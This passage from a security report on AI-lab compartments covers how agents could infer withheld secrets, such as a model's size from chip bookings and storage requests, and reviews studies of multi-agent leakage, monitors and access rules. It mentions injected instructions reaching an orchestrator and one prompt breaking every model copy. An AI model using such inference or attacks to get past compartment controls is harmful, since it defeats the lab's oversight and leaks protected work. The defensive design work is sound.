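The order of the levels creates a problem because the training rule starts at level 2 but formal compartments start only at level 3. A growing laboratory could spend two years at level 2 and train its internal model on all its research, as the company-wide rule allows. When it then creates ALPINE and SUMMIT, the model will already contain the secrets of both, and new codewords and access lists won't remove them.

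A shared model can also undermine the separate encryption keys at level 4. If SUMMIT's servers hold a model trained on ALPINE's files, a thief who has only SUMMIT's keys may get ALPINE's secrets by questioning or fine-tuning the model. Level 4 also requires copies of sensitive data to expire, but knowledge in weights does not expire. The independent assessors who test each compartment at this level should therefore question every model that its members can use and try to fine-tune any model whose weights they can reach.

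If a laboratory discovers that its general model has learned from all ten compartments, it should restrict the model to the few people who belong to all of them. Everyone else would need a model retrained from a version that predates the restricted data, with retrieval or a separate adapter to supply their own compartment's information.

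## Inferring a withheld secret from permitted information

An agent can infer one of ALPINE's secrets even if it has no access to ALPINE's files and none of its weights were trained on ALPINE's data. The clues can be in ordinary documents the agent needs for its own work. Labels, credentials and separate adapters control where ALPINE's text goes, but not what an agent can conclude from other text.

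### Leaks, mosaic inference and rediscovery

Suppose ALPINE is training a model with about 170 billion parameters and keeps the size secret. If Ahmed, who knows the figure, mentions it to Dr. Chen, that is a leak. If her agent calculates the figure by combining the company's chip bookings and storage requests, which it is permitted to see, that is mosaic inference. It is rediscovery if SUMMIT runs its own experiments and concludes that a model of about this size would suit the company's budget.

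A laboratory can tell mosaic inference from rediscovery by asking two groups of 100 agents for ALPINE's secret. The first group gets only public material. The second also gets everything that SUMMIT may read, after the laboratory checks that none of these documents states the answer. If 5 agents in the first group and 40 in the second get it right, SUMMIT's documents explain most of the second group's success. No rule about internal documents could have stopped the 5 in the first group, because they used only public material.

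Rediscovery limits how long any compartment is useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for how long a secret keeps its value, which depends partly on how soon someone else has the same idea. Some secrets give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A compartment's usefulness also depends on how observable the secret is. Outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its published test results, answers and speed, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

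If SUMMIT's agents rediscover ALPINE's method and save it in a shared folder, ALPINE's owner must also choose between ordering the folder restricted, which confirms that the method works, and saying nothing, which lets the method spread.

### The mosaic theory in US secrecy law

US agencies have long argued in court that harmless facts can add up to a secret. They sometimes use this argument to refuse public requests for trivial information under the Freedom of Information Act. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the CIA wanted to withhold the names of institutions that had done research for it, partly because an informed reader might work out who the individual researchers were. The Supreme Court sided with the CIA, reasoning that a fact that looks trivial may matter a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene".

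Lawyers call this kind of inference the mosaic theory. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how the theory developed and described it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. Courts have also used it to limit the government, since a month of someone's movements can reveal habits that no single journey does. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out that a federal appeals court repeated the line from *Sims* in *US v. Maynard* (2010), the first major decision to apply mosaic reasoning to the constitutional limits on searches.

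### The inference problem in databases

Databases that give out totals and averages but withhold individual records have the same difficulty, which computer scientists call the inference problem. A common safeguard is to answer only questions about groups above a certain size, but this is easy to defeat.

Suppose FrontierOrg's reporting tool gives the number of chips in use by any group of at least five projects. An agent asks about five projects and gets 14,000. It then asks about the same five plus ALPINE and gets 24,000. Both questions are allowed, but the agent can subtract one answer from the other to learn that ALPINE is using 10,000 chips. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a user could extract individual records from many databases with limits on group size by asking overlapping questions like these.

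### Two files that reveal nothing separately

In the extreme case, each piece is completely uninformative until someone has the other. Let *S* be 1 if ALPINE uses a certain technique and 0 if it doesn't, with both equally likely. One file contains a random bit, *X*₁. Another contains *X*₂, chosen so that

*S* = *X*₁ XOR *X*₂.

XOR gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *S* |
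|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. If an agent learns only *X*₁ or only *X*₂, *S* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each file alone provides zero bits of information about the secret. An agent that learns both values knows *S* for certain, so the pair provides one bit. A reviewer who checked the files one at a time would correctly approve each of them and still release the secret.

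Real clues rarely divide this neatly, though a laboratory can deliberately divide work so that no agent has every piece. Usually each clue narrows the possibilities a little, and several clues overlap. That makes the secret harder to protect, because an agent denied one clue can often use another, whereas withholding either file above would hide *S* completely.

### Calculating the size of ALPINE's model

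Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating how the parameters should change takes about four more.

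Suppose an agent in SUMMIT helps to plan data storage. It can see that someone has booked 10,000 chips for 30 days, that each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, and that the same project has requested storage for 10 trillion tokens. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so

*C* ≈ 10,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>

and

*N* ≈ *C* / 6*D* ≈ (1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / (6 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup>,

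or about 170 billion parameters.

None of these figures had to come from an ALPINE document. The bookings belong to the team that runs the chips, and the storage request went to the team that runs the disks. An agent that reads both gets a context label that lists both sources but not ALPINE. Label rules track where information came from, so they don't cover a secret that isn't written in any of the sources.

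The estimate is rough. If the chips actually perform between 300 and 500 trillion operations a second, and the run uses between 8 and 15 trillion tokens, the model could have anywhere from about 86 billion to 270 billion parameters. The team may also have booked spare time for failed runs. But another ordinary document could be enough to determine the size. If the storage team expects each saved copy of the weights to occupy 346 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, the model has 173 billion parameters.

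A mismatch between the two estimates could also reveal that the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The calculation from chips would give the number used for each token, while the size of the saved copy would give the total. If each copy took up 1.4 terabytes, the model would have 700 billion parameters but use only about a quarter of them for each token.

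### Inference during training

The agent above records its calculations in a log that the laboratory can read. A model can also combine clues during training, which leaves no such record. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced a way to test for this ability and called it inductive out-of-context reasoning.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances between known cities and five unnamed ones. One statement, for example, put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They used 5,045 examples for each unnamed city and added small errors to the distances. They also left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the unnamed one, so that no single example would reveal the answer. The model then had to name the city without seeing the examples again or writing out its reasoning. It was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also answer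 questions about the local food, which required identifying the city first.

In another task, some models learned from the results of a simulated coin that came up heads 70 per cent of the time, and others from one that came up heads 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models from the probabilities the models gave in their answers. In the parity task, which resembled the XOR example, models saw only whether sums of several hidden bits were odd or even. GPT-3.5 then gave the bits' correct values an average probability of 80 per cent.

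GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested, but results varied a lot, and the models did poorly on complicated patterns. *Connecting the Dots* concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make inferences like these in situations that matter for safety, where the clues would be more varied and mixed with irrelevant text. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

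Newer evidence suggests that the skill doesn't come easily. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data. The prompt had seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. No model reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. However, frontier models are much larger, and an agent that can write notes can take the two steps one at a time.

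The risk for a laboratory is a general model trained on every document without an ALPINE label. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists continual fine-tuning on an organisation's internal documents as one setting where models have to combine facts from their weights. The general model might learn the size of ALPINE's model from thousands of bookings, storage requests and job names. It could still pass the never-trained test, because a model trained without ALPINE's data would have learned the same thing from the other teams' documents.

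### Secrets divided among several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies what happens when each agent holds information that is harmless on its own. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance records. An attacker who asks all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

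The 119 scenarios include both harmful and harmless combinations, so that a defence couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The attacker was an agent running Qwen3-32B. For each defence, the table shows the percentage of times the attacker failed to get the secret and the percentage of times a legitimate user got a harmless answer.

| How the defending agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
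|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about their own data | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also check a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also check earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Share their records and vote, with any one able to refuse | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

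Without special defences, the attacker succeeded against the two weaker models about two times in three. GPT-5 did much better. A record of earlier questions helped it considerably but made Qwen slightly worse. The best combination, Gemini with voting, handled both the harmful and the harmless version of a scenario correctly only 61.8 per cent of the time.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so their figures are close to an upper bound for such an attacker. A real attacker would have to work out which agents to ask and in what order. The voting defence also has a drawback for compartments, because the agents share a record of what they were asked and how they answered. An ALPINE agent would learn a good deal about SUMMIT's work from that record.

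Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, got a very different result and confirmed no cases in which someone could reconstruct a protected fact from material that didn't state it. They ran 485 simulated tasks from business, finance, healthcare and law with different arrangements of agents, then examined single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents, 179,098 cases in all. A judging model flagged 550 possible reconstructions, but the researchers rejected every one after checking it by hand. In 60 of them, one agent's material contained the secret. Ordinary leaks, however, occurred in about 61 to 63 per cent of the tasks.

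These studies are compatible because they tested different things. Patil and colleagues made sure that the pieces would reveal the secret, then tested whether agents could assemble them. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested how often ordinary work exposes such pieces. Their secrets included account numbers and dates of birth, which nobody can deduce from unrelated facts, whereas a model's size can be worked out with simple arithmetic. They also checked only the cases that the judging model had flagged, so they could have missed inferences that it didn't recognise. Still, given this result, a laboratory should fix its leaks first.

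### Tests with stronger models

Search terms are a common source of clues. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company documents and the public web. An adversary saw only the web searches. In one example, an agent searched twice for how much online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market grew in 2020, then ran a different search that included the figure 15 per cent. The adversary could infer that traffic had grown by 15 per cent.

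The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways and compared the results.

| Training | Tasks solved | Tasks in which searches revealed private information |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Rewarded for success only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Rewarded for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Rewarding the model only for success made it search more and reveal more. This should concern laboratories, which have strong reasons to train their research agents that way. With the privacy reward, the model kept almost all of the improvement and named the company in 16.8 per cent of its searches, compared with 42.9 per cent before. Just telling it to protect private information reduced the leakage rate to 25.5 per cent, mostly because it searched less.

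How much an agent's searches reveal also depends on which model is analysing them. On a set of 100 tasks, the original model's searches revealed something in 38.3 per cent of cases when StepFun-3.5-Flash acted as adversary and judge, and in 52.0 per cent when Claude Opus 4.7 did. After privacy training, the figures were 7.3 and 14.3 per cent. Some of the difference may come from Opus judging more generously, but a laboratory can't assume that searches will stay safe as models improve. Gurung and colleagues used documents from only three fictional companies and let the adversary see every search, so the exact rates may not apply to a real laboratory.

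Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents could repeat a well-known study in which researchers identified Netflix customers by comparing film ratings, released without names, with other information. They gave agents a pool of 1,000 anonymous customers and a few ratings from one of them, with some of the scores and dates altered. The agents had only general instructions in plain English. Given just two ratings, GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the original study's specialised method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5.

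In another test, the agents worked on harmless analysis tasks with anonymous records, and nobody asked them to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An agent in SUMMIT might likewise work out the size of ALPINE's model while planning storage and include it in a report as a helpful detail, even though neither the agent nor its user was trying to break a rule.

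### Why agents are better at this than most staff

Most staff would lack the expertise to work out the size of ALPINE's model, but a generalist agent knows the 6*ND* rule and understands storage requests. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives a similar example. A student posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details hidden, mentions that it is a first paper, and elsewhere praises the food near campus. An agent that knows the conference publishes a list of papers and authors can use these clues to narrow the candidates to very few people.

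Agents can also check combinations of documents that nobody would have the patience to check. Ten thousand documents form about 50 million pairs. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 400 years of working days. A thousand instances that each spent one second per pair would finish in 14 hours. Almost all the pairs would be useless, but the time needed to check them no longer offers much protection.

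One advantage people have over agents is that they may remember clues from different tasks, such as a booking seen in March and a storage request seen in June. An agent can connect such clues only through saved notes, and a shared memory for all of SUMMIT's agents would make this easy.

### Restricting combinations

US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A laboratory could do the same with chip bookings and storage requests. Its software would treat them as ordinary company documents until one agent had opened both kinds for the same project, and would then add ALPINE to the label on that agent's context.

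Someone has to identify the dangerous combinations first. This is hard because a thousand facts form about 166 million groups of three, and an agent that can't see the bookings might infer the same secret from the electricity bill. The list of combinations is also sensitive, since it would show a thief where to look. The laboratory can draw up the list by having a test agent inside ALPINE try to infer the compartment's secrets from documents that other teams can read. This test will miss some combinations, and the laboratory should repeat it whenever it gets a better model.

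In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a stricter rule for firms that advise competing companies, under which a consultant's access depends on what she has already read. She can begin with any client in an industry, but once she has opened one bank's files, she can't open a rival bank's.

For mosaic inference, the wall goes between files that are dangerous together. Let *H* be everything that an agent has opened, and let *K* be a dangerous combination. The software refuses a new document *d* if

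*K* ⊆ *H* ∪ {*d*}.

If *K* consists of the bookings and the storage request, the agent may open either one, but not both.

The software must also count what the agent learns indirectly. Otherwise one agent could read the bookings, a second could read the storage request, and both could leave notes that let a third infer the secret. Brewer and Nash dealt with this by restricting what consultants may write as well as what they may read. A laboratory would need to attach a list of sources to each note, and *H* should cover all the agents working for one person or project.

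Some jobs need information from both sides of a compartment boundary, such as checking whether the company has enough storage for its planned training runs. FrontierOrg could give that job to a temporary instance that answers only "enough" or "not enough" and keeps no notes.

### Coarser figures and query budgets

Less precise figures weaken an inference without blocking it. If SUMMIT's agent sees only that the project has booked between 5,000 and 20,000 chips and requested storage for between 5 and 20 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a model size of between about 43 billion and 690 billion parameters. A competitor would learn very little from that. But a storage range that wide may also be useless to whoever has to order the disks, so the team responsible for storage should get exact figures and everyone else should get ranges.

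Software that hides a secret by adding random errors to its answers should save its first answer to each question and repeat it. If each answer instead has a new, independent error of about 20 per cent, an agent that asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers reduces the error to about 2 per cent.

A query budget limits how many questions the agent can ask. With 20 yes-or-no choices, ALPINE's recipe has about a million possible versions. Five yes-or-no answers can divide these into at most 32 groups, so even with the best possible questions, about 33,000 versions typically remain. But the agent can still ask about the five most valuable choices, and it can learn the rest from documents it reads elsewhere.

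Like a limit on documents, the budget has to cover everyone who might share answers, and it shouldn't reset each month while the secret is still valuable. FrontierOrg could let SUMMIT as a whole ask a fixed number of questions about the recipe, after which ALPINE's owner would have to approve each new one. Ordinary software can count the questions, which is safer than asking the model to keep track.

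Instructions to the agent are a weak substitute for any of these limits. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested single agents that combined harmless results from several tools into sensitive conclusions. Safety instructions helped only a little, and special training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Monitoring flows between compartments

RAND's level 3 monitoring flags unusual transfers between compartments, but it won't catch an agent that calculates ALPINE's size, because nothing leaves ALPINE. The agent infers the size within its own context, using documents that teams share with everybody.

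A laboratory could extend the monitoring to flag unusual combinations of files. For example, an agent comparing text sources has no obvious reason to open chip bookings, electricity bills and storage requests for the same project. But the agent might open them out of thoroughness rather than curiosity, so a person would need to review the alert, and the agent may have inferred the secret by then.

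The laboratory could also check agents' writing for secrets. A temporary instance, like the one that looks for rewritten copies of ALPINE's recipe, could compare SUMMIT's reports with a list of ALPINE's secrets and flag any that give the model's size as about 170 billion parameters. This would catch accidental disclosures before they spread.

### Pozen's objection

Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is basically sound but objects to how agencies use it. Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so if an agency need not say what the other pieces are or what they would reveal, nobody can prove it wrong, and it can withhold almost anything. He therefore argued that judges should examine these claims more closely. Jaffer (2010) makes a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*: nobody disputes that trivial facts can become significant together, but governments usually use the theory to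 argue for something. According to Just Security, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US government has relied on the theory increasingly often to refuse requests for records.

The same thing could easily happen in a laboratory. ALPINE's owner could refuse every request from Dr. Chen by arguing that some future model might combine the answer with other information. No one could refute that claim, and the owner would have little reason to approve requests, since the owner would be responsible for a leak while Dr. Chen would bear the delays caused by refusals.

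But a laboratory can test such claims in a way that a court can't. A judge doesn't know what a foreign intelligence service has already collected, whereas FrontierOrg knows exactly which documents SUMMIT's agents can read and can run those agents to see what they infer. Anyone who wants to withhold a harmless-looking fact should therefore have to name the secret at risk and the other facts needed to infer it, and show that an agent can make the inference. Pozen's objection still mostly applies when the feared adversary is an outsider, because the laboratory can only guess what a competitor already has.

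This gives ALPINE's owner a way to decide whether Evans and Farah may see the recommendation from Dr. Chen's agent that 22 per cent of the training data should be code. The owner can give 100 test agents everything that Evans and Farah may already read, give another 100 the same documents plus the number, and ask both groups for the main settings of the recipe. If 4 agents in the first group succeed and 45 in the second, releasing the number is dangerous because it makes the recipe much easier to infer, and the owner could repeat the test with a range such as 15 to 30 per cent. If the groups do about equally well, the owner should release the number to Evans and Farah.

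## Dividing a research task so that no agent sees the whole recipe

Dr. Chen and her SUMMIT colleagues are outside ALPINE, but need-to-know can also apply inside it. An agent that improves one part of the recipe may not need to see the others. If ALPINE's owner gives each part to a separate instance, an attacker who tricks one instance gets only that instance's part, and no instance's transcript contains the whole recipe.

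### One division of the ALPINE recipe

Suppose the recipe has three components. The data mixture sets how much text comes from each source. The architecture is the layout of the model, including the number and width of its layers. The optimiser schedule sets how the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, varies over the run.

ALPINE's staff give each component to a different instance and agree on interfaces, the rules for what may pass between them so that the components fit together.

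| Instance | What it can open | What it learns about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Text sources and past mixtures | The required file format |
| Architecture | Model code and past designs | Vocabulary size, text length and memory limit |
| Optimiser schedule | Past schedules | Number of training steps |

Opaque names hide everything else. "D7" is the data instance's seventh mixture, "A3" is the current architecture and "S2" is the current schedule. A more descriptive name, such as "D7-more-code", would reveal part of the recipe to anyone who saw it in a job queue.

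To test D7, the data instance saves it in a store where it can't open the other components. An ordinary program trains a small model with D7, A3 and S2, measures the model's error on a fixed test and sends back only that number. If the error was 2.80 with D6 and is 2.78 with D7, the data instance can tell that the new mixture is better without knowing anything about A3 or S2. The other two instances test their work in the same way.

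An instance could still learn a little about the architecture by submitting strange schedules and studying their scores, so the program should limit the number of tests.

A harder problem is that the best version of one component often depends on another. A wider model usually needs a lower learning rate, for example. Suppose the architecture instance proposes a wider model, A4, and the schedule instance proposes a gentler schedule, S3. The errors might be:

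| | Schedule S2 | Schedule S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A3 | 2.80 | 2.84 |
| Architecture A4 | 2.86 | 2.70 |

Each change makes the result worse on its own, so both instances would abandon their proposals and miss the best combination. One agent working on both components might have seen that the changes belonged together. The program can still find the best combination by testing every one, but the number of tests grows quickly. With five versions of each of the three components, testing every combination takes 5³ = 125 runs, while starting from one combination and changing one component at a time takes only 13.

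### Why this is weaker than secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that too few pieces reveal nothing at all. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*,

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three people receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5.

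The first two people can subtract the first share from the second to get 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 when only remainders after division by 11 matter. They then subtract 3 from the first share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first person alone knows only that the secret plus the random number leaves a remainder of 10. If the secret were 0, the random number would be 10, and if it were 1, the random number would be 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one random number, so all are still equally likely. To require three shares instead of two, the owner adds a term with *x*² and another random number.

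A research component is different, because an agent can improve an architecture only if it receives a meaningful description of it. Suppose that the simplified recipe of 20 yes-or-no choices has seven about the data, seven about the architecture and six about the schedule. A competitor who guesses each choice correctly nine times out of ten has a 12 per cent chance of getting the whole recipe right without stealing anything. The table shows how stolen pieces change that chance.

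| What the competitor steals | Recipe divided by component | Recipe divided into three secret shares, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 12% |
| One piece (here, the architecture) | 25% | 12% |
| Two pieces (the architecture and data) | 53% | 12% |
| All three pieces | 100% | 100% |

A stolen component, such as ALPINE's data mixture, might also improve the competitor's next model even if he never learns the rest of the recipe. Dividing the task by component therefore limits the damage from a theft but doesn't eliminate it.

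A laboratory can still use secret sharing for the recipe when nobody is working on it, or for the keys that unlock it. From level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting the most sensitive keys so that several parties are needed to use them. Cryptographers can calculate with shares without combining them, but this adds far too much computation for training a large model. It also wouldn't help an agent that has to understand a design to improve it.

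### When every instance has the same weights

Dividing the recipe works well against an attacker who captures one transcript or takes over one instance. An attacker who steals the schedule instance's log gets only six of the 20 choices, because the other 14 were never in that instance's context.

Dividing the task protects much less against a weakness that all copies share. Suppose each of the three instances has a 1 per cent chance of revealing its component to an attacker. If their failures are independent, the chance that the attacker gets all three components is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the same prompt works on every copy and the attacker can send it to all three, the chance is one in a hundred, the same as if one instance held everything. Separate logins and networks, or a different model for each component, would reduce this risk.

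Even when the failures are independent, dividing the recipe among three instances also raises the chance that at least one component leaks from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, because an attacker has three instances to target. That is usually a good trade if the complete recipe is worth much more than its parts, but a poor one if most of the value is in a single idea.

Dividing the task doesn't help if the model has already learned the recipe in training. The laboratory also has to block any messages between the instances outside the approved interfaces. It could still undo the division later by training its next general model on all three instances' transcripts.

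### Putting the parts together

The laboratory eventually has to choose a person, an agent or an ordinary program to assemble the recipe and diagnose its failures.

A human integrator such as Dr. Gupta can read all three components and may notice that A4 and S3 belong together. She is bound by a contract and has a reputation to protect, and an attacker can't practise on copies of her. But she will still remember the complete recipe when she changes jobs, and she may take days to review work that the agents produced in an hour.

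An orchestrator with access to every component can do the same work faster, and the laboratory can delete its context afterwards. While it runs, however, it is the one place where an attacker can steal everything. It also reads material from all the other instances, so a malicious instruction hidden in a data source could reach it through the data instance's report. Its credentials therefore need tighter limits than those of the other instances, and it should have no route to the internet.

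With a program, no person or agent has to read the complete recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this idea at level 3 as "just-in-time coalescing". The company's software assembles the sensitive components only when a particular job runs, then removes the assembled version or restricts access to it. This leaves fewer lasting copies to steal. For ALPINE, it could work as follows:

1. Each instance stores its finished component in encrypted form.
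2. Two of the three people responsible for the components approve the run, which releases the keys to the training servers.
3. The program decrypts the components in the servers' memory, checks that they fit the agreed interfaces and starts training.
4. When the run ends, the program deletes the assembled recipe and the keys.

The servers need some protection too. The same level of the RAND framework includes turning off hibernation, which copies a computer's memory to disk, and clearing sensitive data from memory after use.

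Even if the program assembles the complete recipe just in time, a small test might need it for an hour, and a full training run could need it for a month. The run's saved weights also show the number and size of the model's layers, and a crash report may print settings from all three components. The program should therefore send each error message only to the instance whose component caused it, and the saved weights need ALPINE's label.

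The program can detect that two components don't fit together, but it can't explain a disappointing result, such as a new recipe scoring 2.90 when everyone expected 2.70. A reasonable compromise is to let the program assemble every routine run and call in Dr. Gupta or a temporary agent only when a run fails in a way that the separate instances can't explain. How often that happens depends on how well agents solve problems when each has only some of the facts.

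### Agents that each have some of the facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using a set of 65 decision problems called HiddenBench. Each agent in a group gets shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and private facts, which the group must combine to find the right one. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

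In one problem, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, while West City and East Town look well prepared. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. The other two agents have facts about a supply truck and a fire that together rule out East Town. North Hill is the right answer because people can still get there by road.

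Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but scored about 98 per cent when one agent had all the facts. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the problems, scoring 38.5 per cent after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts.

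Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the problems, to find out whether they were failing to share facts or failing to use them.

| What the agents do | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discuss, with another agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Share one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
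| Disclose everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. But in free discussion, before the private facts came out, they tended to agree on what everyone already knew. Warning GPT-4.1 that others might have different information helped only somewhat, raising its score on three problems from about 23 per cent to 36.7 per cent. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 problems to test a more detailed instruction that asks each agent to consider what the others may know, lack or believe.

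Full disclosure is the only remedy that defeats a laboratory's purpose in dividing the recipe. The structured exchange is more promising because staff can decide in advance what kinds of facts the agents may share. But it worked in these tests partly because the agents could share any fact that mattered, and in ALPINE that might be the fact the laboratory wants to keep secret.

The 30.1 per cent figure also isn't an estimate of how often a divided research team would fail, because Li and colleagues chose problems in which the shared facts are misleading, and ordinary research problems often don't have this feature. A laboratory can also tell its agents exactly which component each of them has.

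### Agents that know their data is divided

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the misleading facts and told the agents what kind of problem they had to solve together. Each agent received an equal slice of the data for a calculation, such as finding the largest of many numbers or sorting a long list. Groups of 2 to 100 agents could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, depending on the test. The researchers ran 1,620 experiments with three open-weight models, along with tests in which one agent had all the data.

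DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average of 36.9 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 16.9 per cent and Qwen3 8.2 per cent. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's scores, first for the group and then for a single agent with the same data. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's task became harder too.

| Number of agents | Combining separate results | Passing results between neighbours | Rearranging all the data |
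|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% / 97% | 62% / 90% | 41% / 80% |
| 10 | 51% / 77% | 22% / 73% | 9% / 60% |
| 50 | 18% / 33% | 6% / 30% | 0% / 27% |

Groups lost the least when each agent could finish its own part and send in one result, and the most when any agent's answer might depend on any other agent's data.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds, which could occur together. In 37.2 per cent of the runs they classified, an agent answered before it had enough information, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9 per cent, the agents gave different final answers. In 28.6 per cent, an agent had received all the data but calculated wrongly, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620.

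*Silo-Bench* concludes that agents communicate well but are poor at combining what they receive. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite, probably because using four short facts is much easier than sorting numbers from 50 agents. The failure counts in *Silo-Bench* also suggest that missing information was at least as common as bad arithmetic. Its test was stricter than a laboratory needs, because every agent had to produce the full answer, while ALPINE requires only one working recipe.

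### Missing information and poor coordination

In both sets of tests, the agents could tell each other everything, so their failures came from poor coordination or reasoning, not from rules that kept a fact from an agent that needed it. A laboratory with compartments would have both problems. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) is closer to that case because it gives two agents a shared goal and privacy rules that limit what each may tell the other.

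FrontierOrg could measure the two problems separately by running the same research tasks in three ways. Suppose one instance with all the information solves 80 per cent of the tasks, three instances that each have part of it but can communicate freely solve 60 per cent, and three that can exchange only the approved interfaces and scores solve 45 per cent. Poor coordination then accounts for a loss of 20 percentage points, and the restrictions for another 15.

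Better discussion rules or a better model might recover much of the 20 points without revealing anything new to anyone. ALPINE's owner would have to widen an interface or let some agent see more of the recipe to recover the 15 points.

Smaller groups may also help. In HiddenBench, discussion raised scores by about 35 percentage points in groups of three agents and by less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of six did better than groups of five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. This measures efficiency, not the quality of the applications, but it is another reason not to divide a recipe among 50 agents if three are enough.

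Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But Li and colleagues found that larger models and models with better individual reasoning weren't reliably better in groups, so a laboratory should test each new model's coordination rather than assume it has improved.

### Which kinds of work divide well

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, giving both roughly the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows how much better or worse teams did than a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

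| Task | Agents that don't communicate | Agents directed by an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team wasted effort by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that everyone could already see.

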